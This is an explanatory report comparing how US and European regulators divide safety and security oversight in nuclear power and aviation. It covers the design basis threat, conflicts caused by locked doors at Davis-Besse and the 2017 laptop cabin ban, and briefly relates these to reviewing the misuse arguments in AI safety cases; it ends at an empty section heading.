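# Separate safety and security regulators in nuclear power and aviation, and what they suggest for reviewing AI misuse risk

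## What safety, security and safeguards mean, and who checks each

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting the harm when one happens. Nuclear security means protecting those facilities from people who intend to steal from them or damage them. Governments write separate rules for the two, as they do in aviation for keeping aircraft fit to fly and for keeping hijackers and bombs off them. One agency can still oversee both. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates both the safety and the security of civilian reactors, while for airliners the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the aircraft and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens the passengers. AI developers now write arguments that their models are adequately protected against misuse, and somebody has to review those arguments. Nuclear power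 and aviation have long experience of choosing reviewers for both accident risks and deliberate threats.

### Safety, security and nuclear safeguards at one plant

The usual definitions come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear standards and inspects nuclear material. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), a report by the agency's outside group of safety experts, takes them from the IAEA glossary. Safety means achieving proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and mitigating their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation. Security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts involving radioactive material or the places that hold it. A later joint report by the IAEA's safety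 and security advisers, announced in the agency's *New Publication* notice, refers to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" instead of malicious ones. This wording looks slightly broader, since it would seem to cover an employee who deliberately props open a locked door but means no harm.

Safety and security share a purpose, which at a nuclear power plant is to prevent a large release of radioactive material. The 2010 group also presumed that the acceptable risk is the same whatever causes the release.

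Nuclear safeguards are checks on the state itself. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, they are technical measures by which the agency independently verifies that a state is not misusing its facilities or diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors use seals and surveillance equipment, among other things, which may help detect a theft but are not installed to prevent one. US regulations also use the word "safeguards" for security. "Safeguards Information" is unclassified but restricted information about security, and a "safeguards contingency plan" is a plan for responding to an attack. This report therefore uses "nuclear safeguards" for the checks on states.

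At an ordinary power reactor beside a river, an earthquake, a burst pipe, a loss of outside electricity and an operator who aligns a circuit wrongly are all safety matters. Armed intruders at the fence, a boat full of explosives, a cyber attack and an employee who disables the alarms for somebody outside are security matters. If the government secretly removed fuel from the plant to make a weapon, that would be a safeguards breach, which nuclear safeguards inspectors would be responsible for detecting. Such removal is less of a concern here than at an enrichment or reprocessing plant, unless the reactor uses fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium. For the same reason, the main security concern at a power reactor is sabotage rather than theft.

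Whether an event is a matter of safety or security depends on its cause, not on what happens to the plant. A fire, for example, burns cables the same way whether it starts by accident or in an attack. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider long-lasting fires when it revised its rule on the attackers a plant must withstand. In the resulting *Design Basis Threat* rule of 2007, the Commission answered that a fire is a result of an attack, not a characteristic of an attacker, and that it had looked at both accidental and malicious fires.

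### Why the evidence differs

Engineers can use operating records to estimate how often a cooling pump fails. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each fails to start once in a thousand tries. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million tries (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Analysts spend much of their effort on whether failures are independent, because one flood can disable both pumps. They can combine such figures across whole sequences of events to estimate how often a plant would suffer serious damage. The result is called a probabilistic safety assessment, and most plants have at least one.

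Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities doesn't work when someone has decided to destroy both. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their plan when the defenders move a guard post. The spare pump still helps because attackers have to reach two targets. The IAEA group warned that a probabilistic safety assessment could help terrorists by laying out a path to major damage.

So security analysts usually work deterministically, which means they assume a certain kind of attack and ask whether the defences would hold. The 2010 group said that probabilistic techniques are hard to apply to security. In *Safety and Security Interface*, a set of IAEA training slides, Koenick (2011) went further and said that security relies only on deterministic methods.

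Records of past attacks can help regulators decide how many attackers a plant should be ready for, but attackers are harder to count than equipment such as pumps. When the NRC made this decision, its staff studied the size of terrorist groups across hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones. They compared the result with the much smaller record of attacks on protected sites and with terrorists' own training manuals. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official US report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. The size of the attacking force is therefore 19 or about five, depending on whether the hijackings count as one attack or four, and both figures describe a past attack rather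 than a future one.

### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a nuclear operator must be able to defend against. It limits how big an attack the operator has to prepare for. A limit is necessary because, as the NRC pointed out to people who wanted plants to be ready for every conceivable attack, one can always imagine a bigger one. According to the NRC, US regulations have contained a design basis threat since 1979.

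The public text, *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), covers both sabotage and the theft of weapons-usable material. It describes attackers who are well trained and willing to kill or be killed. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider, who may pass on information or join the fighting. The text also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attacks. It does not specify the number of attackers or the size of the bombs.

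The IAEA's 2021 guidance on threat assessment describes how a government arrives at such a list. Officials start from a national assessment based on intelligence and past incidents. They identify the adversaries who could cause unacceptable consequences, group them into types, adjust for policy, tailor the result to the particular facility and settle the final text. When officials judge whether an adversary is capable enough to matter, they should ignore the defences already in place. Otherwise they might drop a threat because a fence would stop it, and the operator might then remove the fence because the threat was no longer on the list. They should also describe attackers who could plausibly exist, rather than combine the worst features of every group on file.

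During the policy adjustment, caution tends to raise the assumed attacker capabilities, while weighing costs against benefits may lower them. A design basis threat is therefore partly a forecast about attackers and partly a decision about how much protection a society will pay for. Where regulators set performance goals instead of detailed rules, they give each operator the design basis threat. The operator uses it to devise attack scenarios and design defences, then submits a security plan for the regulator to evaluate.

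The design basis threat also limits the operator's duty. Above a certain level of attacker capability, prime responsibility passes to the state, though the operator may still have to help. Safety has no real equivalent. An operator can leave defence against an air raid to the army, but remains responsible for protecting the plant against earthquakes. US law has long recognised this limit. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an applicant for a reactor licence need not design against attack by an enemy of the country, whether a foreign government or another person.

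Attacks by aircraft became the hard case after 2001. Of the 919 comments on the draft of the 2007 rule, about 820 asked the NRC to consider "beamhenges" (rings of steel beams and cables around reactors to stop an airliner) or some similar barrier. The Commission declined. It reasoned that active defence against aircraft requires military weapons and is more than a private guard force can reasonably be expected to provide, so the job belonged to the Defense Department and other federal bodies. But the NRC had already ordered operators to prepare to limit the damage if an aircraft did hit.

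How strictly a regulator demands proof is separate from how strong an attacker it assumes. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat but drop the fixed minimum of ten armed responders per site, leaving operators to work out their own number. It would also replace "high assurance", the phrase long used for security, with "reasonable assurance", the phrase used for safety. The Commission had decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same in practice.

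### The same line in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the world's aviation standards in annexes to a 1944 treaty. Annex 8 covers airworthiness, meaning whether an aircraft is fit to fly, which a fatigue crack in a wing could affect. Annex 17 covers security, meaning the protection of civil aviation against hijacking, sabotage (such as a bomb in the hold) and other unlawful interference. Aviation has no equivalent of nuclear safeguards.

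Until late 2001, the FAA regulated both aviation safety and aviation security in the United States. It certified aircraft and wrote the security rules for passenger checkpoints, which airlines ran mostly through contractors. After the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which became law on 19 November 2001. The Act created the TSA and made it responsible for civil aviation security, including screening, while the FAA remained responsible for airworthiness. The TSA was first part of the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA, and moved to the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003.

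The NRC responded differently to the same attacks. It kept responsibility for both safety and security, and in 2002 it set up a new internal security office.

### Agencies, departments and documents

People who talk about separating safety from security often don't specify whether they mean the agencies, the departments inside one agency, or only the documents and the people allowed to read them.

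The FAA and the TSA are separate agencies, each with its own head, budget and legal powers. When they disagree, they must negotiate or take the matter to someone with authority over both.

The NRC's security office was a separate department. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Security and Incident Response* page, it developed security policy and was the agency's point of contact with the intelligence services, the police and the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2026, the NRC's *Changes Ahead* announced that the office's programmes would move into the reactor safety office and its inspection work to a new chief inspector. The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* gives the reasons as close coordination between related programmes and direct accountability for them. The security office will dissolve, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes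 in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026). Some of the duties it took on in 2002 had belonged mainly to the NRC's reactor and materials offices. The NRC aimed to finish the reorganisation by mid-summer. At least part of it is in effect, because a final NRC rule on reactor designs already authorised by other departments lists staff in another of the new offices. The agency's remit has not changed, and a June 2026 NRC press release still describes its mission as protecting public health, safety and security.

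Separate documents can exist even where one office does everything, as with the design basis threat. Anyone can read the regulation, but the specific weapons and ammunition are in what the NRC calls adversary characteristics documents, which contain classified or Safeguards Information. Only people with both a clearance and a need to know may see them. The NRC can revise these documents without amending the regulation, as long as the changes stay within its wording, so the assumed attacker can become stronger without any change in the public text.

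Divisions between agencies and divisions in access to information need different remedies. An engineer without a clearance still cannot read a restricted file after two agencies merge, but can be cleared without a merger. Even if the NRC abolished its security office, only some of its staff would be cleared to read restricted files.

In the European Union, some of this work is national and some is shared. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs, while each country's authorities apply common EU rules on aviation security. Nuclear safety and security are mainly national responsibilities, and countries differ on whether one regulator handles both. The European Commission runs its own nuclear safeguards inspections alongside the IAEA's.

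| | Safety | Security | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | NRC | NRC; other federal bodies for threats beyond the design basis | IAEA, under an agreement with the US |
| US aviation | FAA | TSA | Not applicable |
| EU nuclear | National regulators | National authorities, in some countries the safety regulator | IAEA and European Commission |
| EU aviation | EASA and national aviation authorities | National authorities, with European Commission inspections | Not applicable |

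### Safety cases and misuse arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author breaks one large claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, calculations or operating records. A reviewer then looks for claims that the evidence does not support. AI developers have adopted this format. The misuse argument is the part of an AI safety case meant to show that the model will not give unacceptable help to people who want to use it for harm. It usually relies on AI safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its output.

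The problem with the pumps applies here too. Suppose testers get past a filter once in a thousand attempts. If the failures were accidents, that would be a failure rate, and perhaps a good one. For an adversary, it is closer to an estimate of how many attempts a success takes. Someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1,000), and can then pass the trick to others, who may succeed on their first try. The testers' figure also covers only the tricks they thought of. A reviewer cannot judge the claim until told which attackers it covers and what they can do. For a nuclear plant, the design basis threat provides that information.

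## How safety and security measures help or hinder each other

A safety-security interface is any point where a safety measure or decision affects security, or the reverse. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), which safety and security experts wrote for WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, formally defines the term to cover equipment, procedures and administrative arrangements at an operating plant. It also covers interactions inside a regulator or between two regulators. The definition therefore includes both a gate that affects safety and security and a disagreement between two agencies about that gate.

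### Four relations

Engineers who study safety and security together usually distinguish four relations between them: one may depend on the other, they may reinforce each other, they may conflict, or they may be independent.

Safety and security depend on each other. The safety estimate that two pumps fail together once in a million tries holds only if nobody has tampered with them. Security in turn depends on plant systems, because cameras need electricity. The IAEA group warned in 2010 that a maintenance crew cutting power to part of a plant may also switch off surveillance there, and said the operator should then provide a substitute.

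The group's main example of reinforcement is the containment building, the massive structure around the reactor, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident and protects the reactor from an assault. Access controls keep unqualified workers away from radiation and delicate equipment, and keep intruders out of the same rooms. In an evacuation, the entry records help confirm that everybody has left. Spare equipment also serves both aims, but WENRA adds the condition that the spares be strictly separated in space, with controlled access. A spare pump can take over when a bearing breaks, but if it stands beside the first pump, a fire or bomb could disable both.

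Safety and security measures conflict mostly over how freely people can move. Barriers that delay attackers until the police arrive can also slow firefighters or block an escape route. A layout that channels attackers into the guards' line of fire makes the plant harder for everybody else to get around, and a badly placed guard post may have critical equipment in its field of fire. During an attack, guards may have to keep staff out of rooms that they need to reach for safety reasons. Safety measures can also hinder security, since an attacker could use an exit that lets workers out quickly. Reinforced cockpit doors create similar conflicts in aviation.

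Independence is the hardest relation between safety and security measures to be sure of, because equipment that seems unrelated can still interact. At the Surry plant in Virginia, a worn main feedwater pipe burst, and water and steam soaked a security card reader about 50 feet away. According to staff accounts in the NRC's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety*, key cards then stopped opening the plant's doors. One operator was stuck in a stairway for a time, and the plant had to open the control room doors and post guards there.

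### Locked doors

The NRC had known about such failures for years. Its *Assurance of Safety and Safeguards During an Emergency* (1977), a bulletin to reactor operators, described problems at three plants. At one, the outside electricity failed, the reactor shut down, and every electrically locked door to the vital areas (the rooms with equipment essential to safety) stopped working. The blueprints showed the locks on a backup supply, but nobody had connected their control console to it. Operators had to wait for a guard who had the only key within reach. Other keys were locked away or with somebody who didn't know what they opened. Meanwhile, three employees were trapped because both doors on their level were locked and hot water was flowing down the open stairwell. They telephoned for help and a guard released them.

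At the second plant, inspectors found two emergency exits chained and padlocked from the inside. At the third, a technician running tests accidentally shut down the reactor and cut the station's power. The failed locks delayed colleagues coming to help.

When the power fails, an electric lock can delay an operator if it stays shut, but if it opens, the plant loses a locked door that the security rules require. The NRC told operators to check that their locks had backup power and a mechanical override and were tested regularly, and that the keys were held by people who knew how to use them.

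In October 1982 the NRC's executive director appointed a committee to find out whether security requirements were making reactors less safe. According to the NRC's *Impact of Security Practices on Safe Operations* (1983), the committee visited five plants and found no significant effect on operational safety, but it did find the potential for one. Problems were most likely in an emergency, when the access computer might fail, an operator might make a mistake using it, or someone might have locked a door for another purpose. Five plants is a small sample, and the committee was unlikely to be visiting during an emergency.

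Some of the risk came from the regulator's own advice. NRC reviewers had encouraged certain plants to make staff enter personal codes and to install "anti-passback" controls, which refuse a card at the entrance if the system has no record of its holder leaving. A typing mistake could then lock out an operator. NRC rules required neither feature, and the agency now recommended against both. It also warned that security plans and emergency procedures written separately could contradict each other, and suggested adding someone with experience running the plant to the annual security audit.

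The problem continued after the warning. In September 1985, operators at Limerick, near Philadelphia, practised shutting down the reactor from outside the control room. A valve failed to open, and an operator went to open it by hand but found the valve's room locked, as Lochbaum recounts in *Locked out at Limerick* (2011).

### Davis-Besse, 1985

Three months earlier, operators at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, had faced a real emergency. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, and they are still needed after a shutdown because the fuel keeps producing heat. The reactor shut down automatically, and the second pump soon lost the steam that drove it. An operator then pressed the wrong pair of buttons, which cut both steam generators off from the emergency water supply. The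 shift supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but two valves failed to reopen and both emergency pumps had already stopped.

By 1:44 the control room staff could no longer restore the water from where they were. The emergency pumps were three levels below, reachable only through a padlocked hatch. Two operators ran down the stairs, against company policy, and one tossed the keys ahead to the other to save time. The valves were chained and locked in separate rooms. One operator on his way to them had no valve key or door keys, only a plastic card for the card readers. Cards had failed there before, and he worried that his would too.

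The locks caused little delay. According to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), operators opened both valves in about three and a half minutes. Restarting the pumps took longer. The two operators who ran to them had never restarted one, and the investigators attributed a delay of about five minutes to a lack of hands-on training. The steam generators went without water for nearly 12 minutes and essentially boiled dry, but the plant suffered no major damage and released no abnormal amount of radioactivity.

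One serious obstacle came from a safety measure. The plant had another pump, driven by electricity, that staff could once start with a single switch in the control room. In January 1985 the company had closed four of the pump's valves and removed its fuses, because a break in its piping could have affected the emergency pumps in the same rooms. The assistant shift supervisor ran to four places to reopen the valves and replace the fuses. He took about four minutes, while colleagues walking through the same procedure had needed 15 to 20.

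Davis-Besse is therefore weak evidence that security locks endanger reactors, though it better illustrates how much can depend on a few people getting through several locked doors quickly.

### Putting a number on the danger

The NRC keeps a list of "generic issues", which are safety questions that affect many plants. Issue 81 was about locked doors. In 1984 a staff group concluded that people could easily defeat or bypass the locks in an emergency if they had enough time, and the agency marked the issue to be dropped. A 1986 rule then allowed plants to suspend security measures in an emergency and required their access systems to allow for rapid entry and exit. After the Surry accident, the staff took the issue up again.

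An analysis that the NRC dates to 1995 multiplied three probabilities: that the card readers fail during an accident (0.01), that no key or other override works (0.01), and that the operator cannot break through the doors before the core is damaged (0.12 in the worst of the four accident sequences examined). The product is about 1 in 83,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.000012).

The first figure came from 138 activations of a fire-protection system, one of which had disabled the card readers. For the third figure, the staff allowed up to five minutes to fetch tools and up to six minutes to force each of three doors with something like a crowbar, for a total of up to 23 minutes. They assumed that operators would get through within that time in nine cases out of ten, and acknowledged that this assumption was arbitrary.

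They also calculated how often reactor cores would melt if locked doors made operators fail more often, using one existing risk assessment for each of the two main US reactor types. The results below are in core melts per million reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

| Added chance that an operator fails | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
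| None | 14.08 | 24.75 |
| 0.0001 | 14.11 | 24.82 |
| 0.001 | 14.42 | 25.43 |
| 0.01 | 17.54 | 31.49 |
| 0.1 | 49.68 | 92.16 |

An added chance of 0.0001 is about eight times the staff's own estimate, and it hardly changes the result. At that level, fixing the doors would have spared the public 520 person-rem, a measure of radiation dose summed over everyone exposed. The work would have cost about $1.1 million per plant, or $150 million in all, which is nearly $290,000 per person-rem. With limited exceptions, the NRC would order such changes only if they prevented at least ten core melts per million reactor-years. It gave the issue a low priority.

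The multiplication assumes that the three failures are independent, but the NRC's own cases give reason to doubt this. In the 1977 bulletin, a single power failure shut down a reactor and disabled its locks. If whatever disables the card readers always defeated the override too, the product would be 0.0012, a hundred times higher, but core melts would still rise by only about 3%, far below the agency's threshold. The conclusion therefore seems sound for accidents. It doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker could disable the card readers on purpose, and the record of 138 fire-system incidents doesn't show how often that would happen.

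An average can also hide the few accidents in which minutes matter. If doors had delayed the Davis-Besse operators by another 23 minutes, water would have reached the steam generators at about 2:15. In a cautious analysis by the reactor's manufacturer, the top of the core starts to emerge from the water 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater, which would have been at about 2:17. The shift supervisor could also have pumped water straight into the reactor from the control room, but he was holding back because a long shutdown and clean-up would follow.

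Plants can reduce the conflict by locking fewer doors. Taylor (1996), then the NRC's executive director for operations, reported that the Commission had decided in February 1994 to let plants leave all vital area doors unlocked if they met certain conditions. NRC staff reviewed the rules against insiders and found that the way plants applied them did not harm safety, but that some of the rules seemed only marginally effective. A measure that adds so little security is not worth keeping if it makes a plant even slightly less safe.

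The staff dropped Issue 81 for good after a review in 2010. They concluded that operating experience had not changed their assessment and that existing regulations already required prompt access in an emergency. The NRC's June 2026 proposal would move detail from the barrier and access provisions the staff relied on into voluntary guidance. Plants would still have to meet general criteria for access control, but the agency's examples are restricting unauthorised access and verifying who comes in, not getting operators through quickly.

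### What operators must do before a change

Since 2009, US nuclear plant operators have had to look for conflicts between safety and security before they make a change. This requirement is in section 73.58 of the federal nuclear regulations, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009). The NRC created the section in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), a rulemaking that turned orders it had issued after the 2001 attacks into general rules and added some new ones.

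Before a security manager puts a steel gate across a corridor that leads to an emergency pump, the plant's operator must assess whether the gate could harm safety, security or the site's emergency plan. The same duty applies to any change to the plant's configuration, conditions or security, whether planned or unplanned, including building work, maintenance, new procedures and new guard assignments.

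If the assessment reveals a potential conflict, the operator must tell the "appropriate licensee personnel", who would presumably include the shift supervisor and the fire brigade. It must also compensate for the problem or reduce it, so that the plant stays both safe and secure. For example, it could give staff a mechanical key or post a guard who can open the gate. The same steps apply when the conflict runs the other way, such as when a maintenance crew wants to cut the power to a corridor with security cameras.

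Section 73.58 requires the operator to tell only its own staff about a potential conflict between safety and security, not the NRC. It doesn't specify how to weigh a loss of safety against a gain in security, or who decides when the two departments disagree. It covers only changes, so a badly placed door can stay where it is until somebody alters something. It also applies only to operating reactors, though WENRA advises considering security from the earliest stages of design, when a wall can still be moved on the drawings.

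The section also places no duty on the NRC, so it does not require the agency to look for conflicts between safety and security before ordering a new barrier. The operator must assess the effects before installing the barrier and can propose an alternative, but whatever remedy it chooses must comply with NRC requirements, including the order. The anti-passback controls show that NRC staff can miss a conflict. The IAEA group, by contrast, wanted governments and regulators to make sure that security rules do not compromise safety, or the reverse. Many countries try to do this by having a single regulator.

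The current version of section 73.58 in the Code of Federal Regulations also covers reactors licensed under the NRC's new framework for advanced designs. But the NRC has proposed to replace the section with a shorter requirement in its main rule on physical protection and leave the detail to guidance. Operators would still have to evaluate and manage changes that could harm safety or security.

Under the same proposal, an operator could choose to show that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a release above set dose limits, even if no guard or operator intervened. The plant would then be exempt from the rest of the physical protection rule, apparently including the new interface duty. Such a plant may have less need for barriers, but a badly placed lock could still interfere with safety there.

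### Is the acceptable risk the same?

When safety and security measures unavoidably conflict, the IAEA group wanted safety and security staff to minimise the overall risk to the public. This requires measuring accidents and attacks on one scale. The group presumed this was possible, since it held that the acceptable risk is the same for both. There is a good argument for this, because a dose of radiation does the same damage to the body whatever caused the release, and a dollar should go to guards rather than pumps if it would prevent more harm that way.

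Nobody knows how often attacks will happen, but we can calculate how often they would have to happen for a security measure to prevent more harm than it causes. If the locks at a pressurised-water reactor add 0.0001 to the chance that an operator fails, they cause 0.03 extra core melts per million reactor-years, according to the table. If we also assume, purely for illustration, that the locks cut an attacker's chance of causing a core melt by ten percentage points, they prevent more melts than they cause when there are more than 0.3 attacks per million reactor-years (0.03 ÷ 0.1). For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one attack in about 33,000 years. Almost anybody would expect attacks more often than that, so the locks are worth having even without a better estimate.

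If the locks were much worse and added 0.1 to the chance of failure, they would cause about 36 extra core melts per million reactor-years. They would then be worth keeping only if the fleet were attacked more than once every 28 years, and informed people could easily disagree about whether attacks are that frequent.

This method treats the frequency of attacks as fixed, but defences can change it. Good locks might deter an attacker or lead him to choose another target. An attack may also do more harm than an accident that releases the same amount of radiation. The IAEA group warned that knowledge of malicious acts could encourage similar ones, and its chairman wrote that an attack on a nuclear plant might cause particular fear. One can keep the principle of equal acceptable risk by counting imitation and fear as consequences, but then the acceptable frequency should be lower for attacks than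 for such accidents.

Current rules provide no way to check whether accidents and attacks pose equal risk. For accidents, the NRC could compare the risk from Issue 81 with a threshold in core melts per million reactor-years. The design basis threat has no stated frequency, so meeting it does not show how likely a stronger attacker is. The dose limits in the 2026 proposal come from the rules for reactor safety analysis, so operators who chose that option would apply the same limits to attacks as to accidents. But they would still have no estimate of how often attacks beyond the design basis would exceed either limit.

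## The 2017 ban on large electronics in aircraft cabins

On 21 March 2017 the TSA, which had taken over aviation security from the FAA in 2001, ordered airlines flying to the United States from ten airports to keep laptops, tablets and other personal electronics larger than a smartphone out of the cabin. Passengers could still pack them in checked baggage. The order was meant to prevent a bombing, but it also moved many lithium batteries, which occasionally catch fire, into the hold, out of the crew's reach. The FAA tested the fire danger afterwards.

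### The order and the law behind it

The airports were in Amman, Cairo, Istanbul, Kuwait City, Casablanca, Doha, Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Jeddah and Riyadh. The Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Restricts Electronic Device Carry-Ons from 10 International Airports* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, justified the restrictions by saying that "evaluated intelligence" showed terrorist groups still targeting airliners, including by smuggling explosives in consumer items. The department did not publish the intelligence, and said the restrictions would last until the threat changed.

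The United Kingdom announced a similar ban the same day, for flights from Turkey, Lebanon, Jordan, Egypt, Tunisia and Saudi Arabia. Only four countries were on both lists. The British left out the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, home to some of the airlines that the US order affected most. Outsiders could not tell whether the two governments had different intelligence or had interpreted the same intelligence differently.

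The TSA imposed the ban through security directives, which bind US airlines, and emergency amendments, which apply to foreign ones. GAO, Congress's auditor, explains the difference in *International Aviation Security* (2019). The TSA cannot bind foreign airlines directly, but each needs a security programme that the TSA accepts before it can fly to the United States, and an emergency amendment changes that programme.

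These powers are meant to let the TSA act quickly. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* (2019), the head of the TSA can issue a regulation or directive immediately if transportation security requires it, without public notice, public comment, or the department's prior approval. An oversight board then reviews the measure, which can last no more than 90 days unless the board acts on it.

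The same section requires the TSA to work "in conjunction with" the head of the FAA on anything that may affect aviation safety or airline operations. The TSA must also give great weight to the timely views of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. If the head of the FAA notifies the TSA that a security action could make an aircraft less airworthy, the TSA may not take that action unless the Secretary of Transportation approves it. The Secretary oversees the FAA but not the TSA, so the final decision rests with the safety regulator's department.

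This protection depends on the FAA knowing enough to object. It is also unclear whether a hold full of laptops affects "airworthiness". The laptops don't change the aircraft, but engineers designed the hold's fire protection around an assumption about how often fires start. According to Al Arabiya's *Europe regulator says airlines’ tech ban may compromise safety*, the TSA said it had "coordinated closely with the FAA" on the logistics, and that the FAA had told airlines how to handle the batteries. The FAA mentioned no objection in its later papers on the subject.

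### Why a laptop fire is worse in the hold

A lithium-ion cell that is damaged, faulty or too hot can go into thermal runaway, in which chemical reactions inside the cell give off heat that speeds up the reactions. The cell eventually vents flammable gas and may catch fire. It can then heat the next cell until that one fails too. A laptop battery has several cells, so it may reignite after the fire seems to be out.

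When a device catches fire in the cabin, somebody usually notices quickly. The FAA's *The Transportation of Portable Electronic Devices (PED) in Checked Baggage*, a notice sent to airlines in July 2017, repeats the reasoning behind the international rules, which is that the crew can identify the burning device, fight the fire and watch for re-ignition. Airlines train and equip their crews to do this.

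Nobody can do any of that in the hold during a flight. Many airliners have a Class C compartment, with a built-in system that releases halon, a gas that interrupts burning. ICAO's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Cargo Safety Group (CSG)* (2017) describes the limits of such systems. Designers intended them to suppress fires of wood, cloth, paper, rubber and plastics until landing, not to put them out. Even a suppressed fire can leave the compartment far above 200°C, hot enough to send other lithium cells into thermal runaway. The halon also takes time to reach the concentration of about 3 per cent that it needs to work. An older type of hold, Class D, has no halon and relies on the fire using up its oxygen.

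### The suitcase tests

International rules had long allowed laptops in checked baggage, but few passengers put them there, and the FAA knew little about what would happen if one caught fire in the hold. *Portable Electronic Devices Carried by Passengers and Crew* (Stubblefield, 2017), which set out the US position for ICAO, counted 26 incidents involving devices larger than a phone between May 2016 and May 2017, 25 in cabins and one in a hold.

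After the ban began, the FAA's fire laboratory ran ten tests. In each, the testers put a fully charged laptop in a suitcase and pressed a heater against one cell of its battery to force that cell into thermal runaway.

The first five tests used a suitcase packed with clothes, shoes and similar things. In four, the fire stayed inside the case and went out by itself. In the fifth, it burned through and consumed the whole suitcase, perhaps because the battery had made a hole that let in air.

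The testers then strapped an eight-ounce aerosol can of dry shampoo to the laptop's battery. Flames appeared almost immediately, and within 40 seconds the can exploded and fire quickly consumed the bag. In four more tests they also used nail polish remover, hand sanitiser and rubbing alcohol. In three of these a can or bottle burst and started a large fire, and in the fourth the case contained the fire. Passengers are allowed to pack all of these products in checked baggage.

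The explosion might not be strong enough to damage the aircraft's structure. The FAA was more worried that it would dislodge the panels or liners that seal the hold. The halon would then leak out, the fire could grow, and the aircraft could be lost.

These results show what can happen but not how often it would, because the heater made every battery fail and strapping the can to the battery is close to the worst way to pack a suitcase. The halon result is also weaker than it first appears, because the government had never tested halon against a battery fire in luggage, according to a footnote in Stubblefield's paper. It had tested halon on a laptop wrapped in bubble wrap inside a cardboard box, and the halon suppressed that fire. The FAA reasonably inferred from the 40 seconds that halon would come too late for the aerosol can, but it had not observed this in a test.

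An earlier security measure made the dangerous combination of batteries and toiletries more likely. Many toiletries exceed the size limits at security checkpoints, so passengers have to pack them in checked bags, and the laptop ban required them to pack the batteries there too.

### A tenfold rise, but from what?

The FAA and EASA separately estimated how many more cargo fires to expect if passengers' large devices moved from the cabin to the hold. The FAA started from a study that found three detected cargo fires on US-registered aircraft in the ten years from 2002 to 2011. It expected the moved devices alone to cause around five a year. EASA used incidents from 2012 to 2016, allowed for growth in the number of devices and for damage from careless packing, and estimated five to ten incidents a year for European operators. Both agencies concluded that potential cargo fires would increase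 about tenfold.

The figure is rough. Three fires in ten years is 0.3 a year, so five a year is nearly 17 times as many. Both estimates also concern a change across whole national or European fleets, not just flights from ten airports. Stubblefield wrote in the paper for ICAO's October meeting that the available data did not allow an accurate analysis of how likely an incident was, in the hold or in the cabin. Some cabin incidents presumably start while somebody is using or charging the device, and those would not happen in the hold.

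Even if the tenfold figure is right, whether it matters depends on the rate before the ban, as an illustrative calculation shows. The tenfold rise and the middle starting rate come from the ICAO report. The other inputs are assumed: flights last ten hours, the ten airports send 20,000 of them a year to the United States, and one hold fire in ten destroys the aircraft.

Designers of hold fire protection typically assume one fire per ten million flight hours, which gives a ten-hour flight a one-in-a-million chance of a hold fire. If the ban raises that chance tenfold, it adds nine fires per million flights. If one in ten of those fires destroys the aircraft, the ban has to prevent 0.9 bombings per million flights to offset the losses. At 20,000 flights a year, that is one bombing about every 56 years.

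| Hold fires before the ban | Extra fires per million flights | Extra aircraft lost per million flights | Ban breaks even if it prevents one bombing every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million flight hours | 0.9 | 0.09 | 560 years |
| 1 in 10 million flight hours | 9 | 0.9 | 56 years |
| 1 in 1 million flight hours | 90 | 9 | 5.6 years |

If the ban would stop only half of the bombings that would otherwise succeed, such bombings would have to be twice as frequent to justify it, or one every 28 years in the middle row. If only one hold fire in a hundred destroys the aircraft, all the periods in the last column become ten times longer.

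The TSA, though, would have been judging the risk at the time, not an average over decades. The US ban lasted about four months, or some 6,700 flights on these assumptions. In the middle row, the extra fires over those flights would destroy an expected 0.006 aircraft (6,700 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000,000), so the ban was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a bombing during those months by more than 0.6 percentage points. Someone who had read good intelligence about a laptop bomb might easily have believed that it did.

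### From EASA's bulletin to today's rules

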